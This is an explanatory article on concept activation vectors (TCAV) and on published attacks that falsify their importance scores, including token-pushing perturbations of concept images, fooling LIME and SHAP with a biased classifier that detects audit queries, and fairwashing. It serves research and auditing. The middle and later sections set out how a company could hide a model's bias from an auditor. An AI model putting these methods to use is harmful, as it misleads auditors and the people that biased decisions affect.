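# Adversarial Manipulation of Concept Importance Scores in Explanations of Neural Networks

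## How concept importance is measured in a neural network

Concept-based explanations describe a trained neural network's behaviour using ideas that people have names for. For a network that sorts photographs, such a method can give a number for how strongly the label "zebra" depends on stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), as a way to examine a trained network without retraining it.

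TCAV measures how important a concept, such as stripes, is to a class, such as zebras. An analyst supplies a few dozen pictures of the concept. TCAV converts them into a direction inside the network, and then into an importance score for the class. Subtle changes to these pictures can distort the score. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) altered pictures of corgis to raise the score of "corgi" for the class "honeycomb", and used the same technique to make stripes look irrelevant to zebras.

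### Layers and activations

A network that classifies images is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. The first layer takes the image's pixel values, and the last outputs one number per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

An input's activation at a layer is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. TCAV treats an activation with $m$ entries as a point in $m$-dimensional space. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, the numbers form a block with a width, a height and a number of channels, which TCAV flattens into a single list.

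Choosing a layer $l$ splits the network into two parts. The first maps an image $x$ to its activation $f_l(x)$ at that layer, and the second, $h_{l,k}$, maps that activation to the logit of class $k$. A person usually learns nothing from reading the individual entries of $f_l(x)$, because few of them correspond to anything with a name.

### Why explanations by pixel fell short

Before TCAV, the popular way to explain an image classifier was the saliency map, which marks how much each pixel matters. A basic map shows the derivative $\partial h_k(x)/\partial x_{a,b}$, the rate at which the logit of class $k$ changes as the pixel at position $(a,b)$ changes. Each map covers only one image, so someone who wants to know whether ears matter for the class "cat" has to look through many maps and form an impression, with no way to measure the importance of ears directly. *Explaining Explainability*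 (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) adds that even an accurate map shows only where in the image the classifier is sensitive, not whether the colour, texture or shape of that region matters.

Kim and colleagues measured how much people learn from saliency maps. They built a dataset of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a written caption, and trained four networks, each on a version with a different probability of wrong captions. A network could rely on the picture, the caption, or both. The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had relied on the picture. They then showed saliency maps from two of the networks to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who rated how important the picture and the caption were. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were "very confident" about as often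 when wrong as when right.

TCAV scores for the same networks followed the accuracy results closely. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers read the TCAV scores as numbers while the volunteers had to interpret images. Still, the volunteers did no better than chance on a two-way question, so the images failed as explanations, and this result did much to support explanations based on concepts.

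### Adversarial examples

Kim and colleagues also listed evidence that saliency maps are fragile, including work by Ghorbani and colleagues on adversarial attacks against them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network's output changes a great deal. The usual limit on the change applies pixel by pixel. If $\delta$ is the change to image $x$, the attacker must keep

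$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon ,$$

which means that no colour value of any pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Brown and Kvinge set $\varepsilon$ to 8/255. On the common scale from 0 to 255, each value can then shift by at most 8 steps.

Attackers find a suitable $\delta$ with the same derivatives that make a saliency map. They compute how the output responds to each pixel, move every pixel a small step in the direction that brings the output closer to what they want, cut back any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$, and repeat. This is called projected gradient descent, and Brown and Kvinge run it for 20 steps. Kim and colleagues needed only one step to make a network label an image of near-random noise "zebra", and did the same with an ordinary photograph of something else.

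The classic attack targets the predicted class, but the same method can replace the logit with any number that the network computes smoothly from an image, such as an activation at a middle layer.

### From example images to a direction

TCAV starts with a set of images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a comparison set, usually of random photographs. Neither set has to come from the training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes, so an analyst can test "red" or "female" on a network that has no such label. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" was more important to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier visualisations, in which the network's idealised dumbbell included an arm holding it.

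The analyst runs both sets through the network and records their activations at layer $l$, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. This means finding a vector $v$ and a number $b$ such that $a \cdot v + b$ is positive for the activations $a$ of concept examples and negative for the others. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the concept examples. Scaled to length 1, it is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Kim and colleagues use a classifier to compute the CAV; the simplest alternative is to take the difference between the mean activations of the two sets.

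The two sets of activations often overlap, and Nicolson and colleagues put the usual accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95%. Accuracy on held-out examples also gives a rough idea of where in the network a concept becomes detectable. Kim and colleagues could separate colours well at every layer, whereas people and objects became easier to separate in later layers. A clean separation shows that the activations carry information about stripes, but not that the zebra logit depends on that information. The next step of the method addresses whether it does.

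### From a direction to a score

Take one of the explained images, a photograph of a zebra, and shift its activation a tiny distance along the CAV. The logit for "zebra" will rise or fall. The rate at which it does so is the directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + t\,v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{t} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v .$$

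Here $C$ is the concept, and $\nabla h_{l,k}$ is the gradient, the list of rates at which the logit changes with each entry of the activation. The right-hand side is easy to compute because software that trains networks already produces gradients. $S$ depends on both the gradient, which comes from the network and the explained image, and the vector $v$, which comes from the concept and comparison examples.

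One image gives one value of $S$. To speak about the whole class, Kim and colleagues count how many of the explained images $X_k$ have a positive one:

$$\text{sign-count score} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|} .$$

This is the original TCAV score, which lies between 0 and 1. In the standard reading, given in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026), a score near 1 means the concept pushes images towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes them away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

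Kim and colleagues noted in passing that one could also take the size of the sensitivities into account. The magnitude score does this by averaging them:

$$\text{magnitude score} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} S_{C,k,l}(x) .$$

Brown and Kvinge report their attacks in this form. They also average over the images the network classifies as zebras, whereas Kim and colleagues use the images labeled "zebra". The two groups are nearly the same for an accurate network.

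### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer produces two numbers per image. Striped examples have mean activation $(4,1)$, and random comparison examples have mean activation $(1,1)$. The difference is $(3,0)$, and scaling it to length 1 gives the CAV $v = (1,0)$. Dotted examples have mean activation $(1,4)$, so the CAV for "dotted" is $(0,1)$.

The five images being explained are photographs of zebras. Each image's activation has a second coordinate of 1, the same as for an average random image, which is reasonable because zebras have no dots. The gradient of the zebra logit differs between photographs because the rest of the network is nonlinear.

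| Zebra image | Gradient | $S$ for "striped" | $S$ for "dotted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, −2) | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| **Sign-count score** | | **0.8** | **0** |
| **Magnitude score** | | **1.2** | **−1** |

Four of the five photographs have a positive derivative for "striped", so the score is 0.8. The average of the five values is $6/5 = 1.2$. For "dotted", no value is positive, so the score is 0. Image 4, where the derivative is zero, counts the same as image 3, where it is −2. As expected, both scores indicate that stripes raise the zebra logit and dots lower it.

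### When the two scores disagree

The two scores can easily disagree. If the gradient of image 5 were $(-11,-1)$ rather than $(-1,-1)$, the sign-count score for "striped" would still be 0.8, but the magnitude score would drop to −0.8, so the scores would disagree on whether stripes favour the class or count against it. If all five gradients were instead divided by 100, the sign-count score would stay at 0.8, but the magnitude score would shrink to 0.012, too little to matter for any prediction.

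The sign-count and magnitude scores also differ in how they respond to derivatives close to zero. In the example, a derivative that changes from 0.001 to −0.001 lowers the sign-count score by 0.2 and the magnitude score by 0.0004. *$\alpha$-TCAV* (2026), which proposes a more general version of the method, criticises the sign-based definition for ignoring magnitudes and for its jump at zero.

In *Best of both worlds* (2021), Schrouff, Baur and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal from vertical bars. The bars were red or green at random, so colour was useless for the task. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images, but its activations still carried information about colour. TCAV rated colour as significant in two of three layers, although the derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation. An analyst who saw only the significance result would have concluded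 that the network used colour.

De Santis, Campi and colleagues, in *Visual-TCAV* (2024), found a related failure in networks trained on pictures with text tags, a set-up much like Kim and colleagues' caption experiment. For a network trained without tags, the sign-count score was high for the objects and correctly showed no positive sensitivity to the tags. For the other networks, it was high for both objects and tags, even though the accuracy results showed that the two contributed to very different degrees. This somewhat weakens the original caption experiment, because the sign-count score can show that a network has linked a concept to a class but is a poor guide to how much the concept contributes.

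If no non-linear step follows the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every image, and so is the derivative. Nicolson and colleagues point out that the sign-count score for a single CAV is then exactly 0 or 1, however weak the effect.

The magnitude score can also mislead. Large positive and negative sensitivities cancel in the average, so a concept that matters greatly for each image can score near zero. The score also has no fixed scale. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the open-source explanation library Captum, tests "striped" on 50 photographs of zebras with two different random comparison sets. At one layer, the sign-count score is 1.0 with both sets, while the magnitude score is 2.20 with one and 1.08 with the other. Part of that gap may come from the length of the CAV. Captum uses the classifier's weights as the CAV, and a longer weight vector scales up every derivative in proportion.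 Scaling the CAV to length 1, as in the definition above, removes that source of variation.

Even "magnitude" has more than one definition. The Captum source code computes the plain average given above, but the library's documentation, *Concept-based Interpretability*, gives a different formula, the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities. In the worked example, this formula gives $7/8 = 0.875$ for "striped", where the average is 1.2, and 0 for "dotted", where the average is −1. Language researchers have also made their own variants. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, uses the raw derivative instead of a count and squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1 to compare it with differences between probabilities. Readers therefore have to check which formula produced each published "TCAV score" before comparing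 them.

### Comparing one concept with another

In relative TCAV, the analyst replaces the random photographs with examples of a second concept, so the CAV points from that concept to the one of interest. Kim and colleagues recommend this for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs often point in similar directions. With more than two concepts, they compare one with a mixture of the rest, such as stripes with a mixture of dots and mesh. Many of the results in their paper, including those on zebras, are relative scores.

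In the worked example, the difference between the striped and dotted means is $(3,-3)$, so the relative CAV is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The five derivatives are 3, 2, 3, 3 and 0, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The sign-count score is again 0.8, but the magnitude score rises from 1.2 to about 1.56 because the negative effect of dots on the class output now adds to the apparent importance of stripes. A high relative score can therefore come from either concept. If stripes have no effect on the class output and dots strongly lower it, "striped" will still score well against "dotted".

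### Testing whether a score is more than chance

A linear classifier will produce a boundary between almost any two sets of images. Random photographs under the heading "concept" therefore also yield a CAV, and that CAV also yields a score. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the procedure many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random comparison examples in each run. A meaningful concept should lead to similar scores throughout. They then apply a two-sided t-test to see whether the scores differ from 0.5. With $n$ runs, mean score $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

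$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}} ,$$

and a value far from zero counts as evidence that the concept is related to the class. A Bonferroni correction, which here halves the threshold for significance, reduces false positives further.

The test has caught real errors. At one layer of the network GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the CAVs behind that score failed the test. The CAVs that passed consistently ranked "striped" first.

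Later users have changed the details of the significance test. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of CAVs that separate one random set from another, rather than with the fixed value 0.5. The average score of these random CAVs is often close to 0.5, but not always. Nicolson and colleagues require a p-value below 0.01, while the Captum tutorial uses 0.05 and a handful of random sets. Brown and Kvinge use 70 sets of 50 random images each and run the test on magnitude scores. Because scores vary between runs, users also commonly report the average over all runs.

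With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, a mean score of 0.52 gives $t \approx 4.5$ and passes the test easily. A significant result is therefore very weak evidence that a concept is important. Repeating the runs also cannot average out flaws in the concept examples, because only the comparison examples change between runs.

### Where concept activation vectors are in use

Medicine was the first serious application. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors look for. For grade 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to put less weight on that sign. Nicolson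 and colleagues list later studies on skin cancer, breast cancer and tissue samples. Outside medicine, McGrath and colleagues used concept-based methods to study the chess knowledge of AlphaZero, a network that learned the game by playing against itself, and *TPCAV* adapts TCAV to networks that work on genomic data. In language models, CAVs are also used to change the output, not just to describe it. Wenkmann and Garreau describe work in which researchers add a concept vector to a model's activations, or subtract it, while the model generates text, to shift traits such as sentiment or honesty.

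## What an importance score is taken to prove, and where it can be falsified

A doctor who reads that a type of aneurysm has a high score for one grade of eye disease will probably conclude that the network relies on aneurysms when it assigns that grade. The score itself is a narrower fact. It describes how the class output responds to a tiny shift of the activations in one direction at one layer. Getting from there to the doctor's conclusion takes four premises:

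1. The concept examples stand for the concept inside the network, and not just to the people who chose them.
2. The comparison examples differ from the concept examples only in that concept.
3. The direction that separates the two sets represents that concept alone.
4. The derivative along that direction, at the explained images, reflects how the network decides.

All four can fail in an honest analysis, and an attacker can make any of them fail on purpose.

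### Where the premises fail

People choose concept examples by eye, but the CAV depends on the activations those images produce, and images that look right can produce the wrong activations. Brown and Kvinge showed this with altered images of corgis and with random noise. When they added noise to pictures of stripes, the magnitude score of "striped" for zebras fell from 0.90 to 0.62 at one layer but barely changed at two others.

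A network may also have no clear representation of the concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested it with clinical concepts that experts had labelled. The linear classifiers trained to separate concept images from random images were only 50 to 65% accurate, little better than guessing. The importance scores still looked much like those from more accurate classifiers, so someone who saw only the scores would have had no warning. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue, but do not measure, that a CAV for medical images may mean less for minority patients if the concept examples come from the majority population.

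To get better classifiers, Nicolson and colleagues replaced the random images with images that the experts had labelled as lacking the feature. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%, but the CAVs became harder to interpret. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" was now closer to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, although the two concepts are opposites. The researchers suspect this happened because both concepts shared comparison images. The pattern did not appear with random images. They trusted neither version of the medical scores.

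Using random photographs for comparison also introduces bias. Brown and Kvinge took their striped examples from a collection of textures and their comparison examples from ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show objects. The two sets therefore differ in whether they show objects as well as in stripes, and a linear classifier will use any difference that helps separate them. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes the choice of comparison data as "rather arbitrary" and warns that scores may depend strongly on it.

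The direction can also mix concepts because the network mixes them. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes, so they would know which concepts each class depends on. In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In another, only triangles could be red. They trained a network on each version and tested concept importance for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and triangles. For the first network, only those two concepts scored high across several layers. For the second, "red" also scored high, because the CAVs for red and triangle were similar. The second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, so the researchers think the network is unlikely to have used colour.

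I would not lean too hard on that last step.

In that dataset a red shape is always a triangle, so a network could use redness as extra evidence without making any mistakes on those images. The score for "red" may therefore be partly right, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network uses redness.

Finally, the derivative measures only the effect of a tiny step away from each explained image. In the two-number layer from the worked example, suppose the zebra logit equals the first number up to 3 and stays at 3 beyond that. If every zebra photograph has a first number of 4, a tiny step along the CAV for stripes does not change the logit. All the derivatives are zero, so the sign-count score is 0, which under the standard reading means that stripes push images away from the class. Yet removing the stripes would bring the first number down to 1 and lower the logit from 3 to 1.

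The sign of a concept's influence can also depend on the layer. For the Elements class "solid red squares", Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at a later layer, although the network encoded shapes well at both. We would expect a negative influence because a cross is not a square, but an analyst who tested only the earlier layer would have concluded that the influence was positive.

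### A concept method as a function of four inputs

In Brown and Kvinge's formal view, every concept-based method $T$ turns four inputs into one output:

$$\text{output} = T(f, P_C, N_C, I) .$$

Here $f$ is the model, $P_C$ the examples of concept $C$, $N_C$ the comparison examples and $I$ the thing to explain. For TCAV, $I$ is the set of images to explain, and the output is a number. The same form fits faceted feature visualization, which generates a picture of what one neuron responds to and steers that picture towards a concept. In that method, $I$ is the neuron's position and the output is an image.

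To define an attack, they add a function $F$ that measures how much two outputs differ. For TCAV this could be the absolute difference between two scores. The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to each concept image, within the usual limit $\varepsilon$, and so turns $P_C$ into an altered set $\hat{P}_C$. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the changes that solve

$$\max_{\{\delta_i\}} \; F\big(T(f, P_C, N_C, I),\; T(f, \hat{P}_C, N_C, I)\big) .$$

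This makes the result for concept $C$ as different as possible from the honest one, in either direction. A targeted attack needs a second concept $C'$ and solves

$$\min_{\{\delta_i\}} \; F\big(T(f, P_{C'}, N_{C'}, I),\; T(f, \hat{P}_C, N_C, I)\big) ,$$

so that the result for $C$ comes as close as possible to the honest result for $C'$. In the worked example, "striped" had a magnitude score of 1.2 for zebras and "dotted" had −1. A perfect targeted attack on the dotted pictures, with "striped" as the target, would raise the score of "dotted" to 1.2.

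Each input gives an attacker a different way to break the inference:

| Input | What an attacker can do | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Concept examples | Change pixels so that the activations move | The examples stand for the concept inside the network |
| Comparison examples | Alter or select images so that the sets differ in something else | The two sets differ only in the concept |
| Model | Retrain it so that its internal representation or gradients change but its predictions do not | The direction represents the concept alone, or the derivative reflects how the network decides |
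| Explained images | Alter or select the images behind the score | The derivative at those images reflects how the network decides |

The rows overlap somewhat, because tampering with either image set also corrupts the direction. Brown and Kvinge attack only the concept examples and leave the other three inputs to future work. Kim and colleagues had already tested the fourth on a small scale, using altered images that the network mistook for zebras. The scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras.

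The four inputs do not include the analyst's choices, such as the layer. For "cross" and "solid red squares", a dishonest analyst could determine the sign of the result by choosing which layer to report, without altering any images. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) discusses the same problem for explanations that describe what would have changed a decision. Often several such explanations are valid, and whoever chooses between them can easily avoid those that mention a sensitive attribute.

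### Who would attack, and with what access

Brown and Kvinge assume an attacker who can read and change the concept examples, before or after someone collects them. The attacker also needs the model or a substitute. A substitute can be enough because the paper's token-pushing attack often works on a different network from the one used to prepare it. The attacker does not need to know which concept method the analyst will use.

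A shared set of concept examples is an attractive target, even for an attacker with no particular victim in mind, because many people reuse it. Researchers and practitioners may all take their pictures of stripes from one central collection, and anyone who alters that collection distorts every later analysis that uses it, whichever class is being explained. An altered photograph of a zebra affects only the explanation of that photograph.

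A rival might manipulate importance scores to get a sound model withdrawn. Brown and Kvinge give the example of a network that recognises stop signs, which are red in North America. An untargeted attack could make "red" look unimportant, and users would wonder what the network was relying on instead. A targeted attack could give "blue sky" the score that "red" should have. Since the weather is irrelevant to whether a sign is a stop sign, the network would seem to have learned an accidental feature of its training photographs. In both cases the network works as well as before, but its owner may take it out of service. The rival probably has no access to the network and would have to prepare the attack on a substitute.

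A company that supplies the concept examples for its own audit is much better placed to falsify the score. Suppose its network screens photographs of job applicants and relies on gender, and an auditor asks for the score of "female". The company has the network, so it can alter the example pictures and test the effect of each change before handing them over. If the auditor has no originals for comparison, the changes only have to look natural. The company may not need to alter any pictures if it can find a selection of real photographs that gives a low score. An auditor who finds no significant effect because the examples were bad could wrongly conclude that the network is fair.

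### Why this differs from fooling the classifier

An attack on concept examples changes the importance score but leaves the network and all its predictions unchanged, unlike an ordinary adversarial attack, which is meant to cause a wrong prediction. Tests of the network's accuracy therefore won't reveal the attack. It causes harm when a person later acts on the score.

Researchers had already manipulated other kinds of explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that small changes to an image can alter its saliency map without changing the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues used such changes to produce almost any map they chose, while Heo and colleagues produced misleading maps by altering the model instead of the image. Saliency maps don't use concept examples, so Brown and Kvinge argue that these attacks do not carry over straightforwardly to concept-based explanations.

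### How a biased model can fool LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP are popular methods for explaining a model's individual decisions, often about a person described by a row of data. Both make many altered copies of the row, record the model's decision on each, and fit a simple model to the results to estimate how much each feature contributed. They need no access to the model's internals. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that many altered copies do not resemble real people.

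Their attacker wants to deploy a biased classifier $f$, for instance for bail or credit, but must first let regulators query it. The attacker trains a second classifier to tell real rows from altered copies, and then deploys the combination

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\psi$ is a harmless classifier that ignores the sensitive feature. Real people get the biased decision, while the explanation mostly describes $\psi$.

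Slack and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, with a classifier that used only race. When $\psi$ used one invented feature unrelated to race, LIME ranked that feature first for every held-out defendant. In one example, the weight of race went from −0.42 to 0, and the invented feature received a weight of 0.42. The attack on SHAP removed race from first place for 84% of defendants with one invented feature but 67% with two, because SHAP tends to spread importance over several features when no single one explains the decision.

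When the attack targeted LIME, the combined classifier agreed with the biased one on every held-out case in all three datasets tested, so hiding the bias did not change its decisions on those cases. When it targeted SHAP, agreement was 91% on COMPAS and as low as 75% on a dataset about crime in US communities, so some real cases received the harmless decision. The attacker also has to guess the explanation method, at least in part, because classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

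TCAV does not query the model on altered copies of the explained images, so this trick does not apply to it directly. Slack and colleagues left open whether gradient-based methods, which include TCAV, have similar weaknesses.

### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means making a biased model look fair through its explanations. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which a company explains its model with a simpler one, such as a short list of rules. The usual check on the simpler model is its fidelity, the share of cases where it gives the same answer as the original. The company searches for a simple model that has high fidelity but is much fairer than the original, and presents it as the explanation. An earlier paper by the group, *Fairwashing* (2019), introduced the idea and LaundryML, an algorithm that performs the search.

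A simple model can have high fidelity to the original and still understate the gap in how the original treats two groups. Suppose the original approves 50% of men and 34% of women, a gap of 16 percentage points, and the two groups are the same size. A simple model that changes the answer from yes to no for 8% of all men, and otherwise copies the original, halves the gap but still agrees with the original on 96% of all people.

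Aïvodji and colleagues found much the same with real data. Across several kinds of model and four measures of fairness, they could produce explanations at most half as unfair as the original. Fidelity stayed above 96% on data about bank marketing, 92% on income, 90% on credit default and 81% on COMPAS. It stayed comparable for people outside the group the explanation was built for (the "suing group") and after the company updated its model, although they had expected a poor fit in both cases. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a drop in fidelity to expose the manipulation.

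TCAV doesn't use a simpler model, but an untargeted attack that alters the examples of a sensitive concept would still hide the network's reliance on that concept.

### Audits that rest on explanations

Popoola and Sheppard generalize from the attacks on LIME and SHAP. They argue that for any explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair one that receive the same explanations, so the method cannot certify that a model is fair. Their proof is a sketch, and it assumes that the unfair model can behave fairly on every input the auditor tries. The claim is weaker when the auditor can test the model on the real cases it decides.

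TCAV falls outside this claim because it uses activations and gradients as well as outputs. An auditor with that access is harder to deceive with a model that only switches its answers. But TCAV also depends on a concept set, which gives whoever supplies it a way to manipulate the scores that does not exist in LIME or SHAP.

Audits that use no explanations have a similar weakness. They often compare approval rates between groups in a sample of data, which a company can manipulate to appear compliant. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines this manipulation and describes an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to detect it.

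Some recent results favour the auditors. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack by Slack and colleagues and reports that a quality measure called AXE always rated the correct explanations above the manipulated ones, without knowing the truth in advance. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) covers companies that falsify the model's answers rather than its explanations. The method looks for inconsistencies between two sources of information about the model. On census data, it had an 80% chance of detecting decisions flipped at random, but only a 57% chance when the company shifted the model's scores. For a TCAV audit, the closest equivalent to a second source would be a set of concept examples chosen without the company's involvement.

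## Altering the images that define the concept

To falsify the score of "striped" without changing the network, an attacker has to change the activations that the striped pictures produce in it. Brown and Kvinge published a way to do this in 2021 and presented it at a computer-vision workshop in 2023. They call a concept example a "token" and their method the token-pushing attack. The attacker picks a point in the activation space of one layer, then slightly changes the pixels of each concept example to move its activation towards that point. TCAV computes the concept's direction from these altered activations, so the scores change too.

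### Where the activations go

In the untargeted attack, the pictures should stop standing for stripes. The attacker therefore aims for the average activation of images that have nothing to do with stripes. For a set $U$ of such images, this average, or centroid, is

$$\mu_U = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{x \in U} f_l(x) .$$

Brown and Kvinge used 1,000 random ImageNet photographs for $U$. Their comparison examples were also random ImageNet photographs, so the attack pushes the striped pictures into the middle of the group that the linear classifier has to separate them from.

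The targeted attack uses the centroid $\mu_{C'}$ of the activations of examples of another concept $C'$. For example, to make corgis score like honeycomb patterns, the attacker averages the activations of honeycomb images and alters the corgi images so that their activations move toward that average.

Either way, the attacker takes the concept examples one at a time. For picture $x_i$ and centroid $\mu$, the best change is

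$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \| f_l(x_i + \delta) - \mu \| ,$$

the one that brings the activation as close as possible to the centroid while no colour value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. No formula gives this $\delta_i$ directly, so the attacker approaches it with projected gradient descent, starting from the unchanged picture. The quantity to lower is the distance from the picture's activation to $\mu$. With a small fixed step $\alpha$, and with "clip" standing for the cut-back to the limit $\varepsilon$, one round is

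$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta \| f_l(x_i+\delta) - \mu \|\Big) .$$

Altering a set of 40 pictures at 20 rounds each takes 800 rounds, and each round uses only the early part of the network. Brown and Kvinge ran their experiments on single graphics processors, one of them rented through Google Colab, so an attacker could afford the computation.

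### Why the attacker can ignore the explanation method

The objective depends only on the layers up to $l$, the concept examples and a centroid, not on a class, the explained images or an importance score. The attack corrupts the linear classifier that produces the CAV. Many concept-based methods train such a classifier, so one altered set of striped pictures works against any of these methods.

This attack gives the attacker less control over the score. The attacker minimises a distance and hopes that this changes the score, which is the goal in the general definition of an attack on a concept method. Changing the score directly would mean working out how each pixel affects the training of the classifier, and then how the classifier affects the derivatives for one particular class. A direct attack might well be stronger, but it would be specific to that class and that formula. Brown and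 Kvinge relate the indirect approach to earlier work by Inkawhich and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, who attacked networks' predictions through their hidden layers.

### The worked example under attack

In the layer with two numbers per image, the striped examples had mean activation $(4,1)$ and the random ones $(1,1)$. Suppose an untargeted attack pushes the striped examples towards the random centroid and moves their mean to $(1.5,1.5)$. The difference from the random mean is now $(0.5,0.5)$, so the CAV is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The derivatives for the five zebra photographs become 1, 0, −1, 3 and −2, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so only two are positive.

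Now suppose a targeted attack pushes the dotted pictures towards the striped centroid, moving their mean from $(1,4)$ to $(4,2)$. The new CAV is $(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$, and the derivatives are 5, 2, 1, 9 and −4, each divided by $\sqrt{10}$.

| Concept examples | Mean activation | CAV | Sign-count score | Magnitude score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, original | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Striped, untargeted attack | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1)/√2 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
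| Dotted, original | (1, 4) | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Dotted, targeted attack | (4, 2) | (3, 1)/√10 | 0.8 | 0.82 |

The gradients are the same in all four rows because the network and the zebra photographs have not changed. Moving the dotted pictures near the striped centroid at $(4,1)$, without reaching it, was enough to give "dotted" the same sign-count score as "striped" and about two thirds of its magnitude score.

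The untargeted attack is less predictable. If the striped pictures had moved to $(1.5,1)$ instead of $(1.5,1.5)$, they would have ended up closer to the random centroid, which better meets the attacker's objective. Yet the CAV would still be $(1,0)$ and neither score would have changed. The effect on the scores depends on whether the small difference that remains still points the same way. In a real network it probably won't, because a layer produces hundreds of thousands of numbers per image and a change to the pixels moves nearly all of them. The classifier can still find a difference, because in a space with that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 40 points from any other 50.

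### Stripes and zebras

The main experiments use InceptionV1, an image network also known as GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. Its middle layers are named from mixed3a (earlier) to mixed4e (later). Brown and Kvinge drew random sets of 40 striped pictures from the Describable Textures Dataset. They computed the magnitude score of "striped" for zebras once with each of their 70 non-overlapping sets of 50 random photographs, then repeated everything with altered pictures. They prepared the attack at one layer and computed TCAV at every layer, so the results also show what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong layer.

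| Striped pictures | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| With Gaussian noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Attacked at the logits | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Attacked at mixed3a | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Attacked at mixed3b | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Attacked at mixed4a | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Attacked at mixed4b | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
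| Attacked at mixed4c | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Attacked at mixed4d | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The columns give the layer at which TCAV computes the score. All 28 scores under attack lie between 0.17 and 0.44, and each is at least a third lower than the score for the unaltered pictures.

Knowing which layer the analyst used did not help the attacker. In each column, the attack prepared at that layer was the weakest or second weakest of the six centroid attacks. At mixed4b, for example, the attack prepared there left a score of 0.42, while the one prepared at mixed4d lowered it to 0.18. Brown and Kvinge say only that attacks on other layers often worked comparably well. The worked example suggests a possible reason. An attack at the analyst's own layer shortens the distance to the random centroid, which does not necessarily change the CAV's direction, whereas at other layers the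 activations move in a less orderly way. However, many of the differences are small compared with the margins of error, so the pattern may be partly due to chance.

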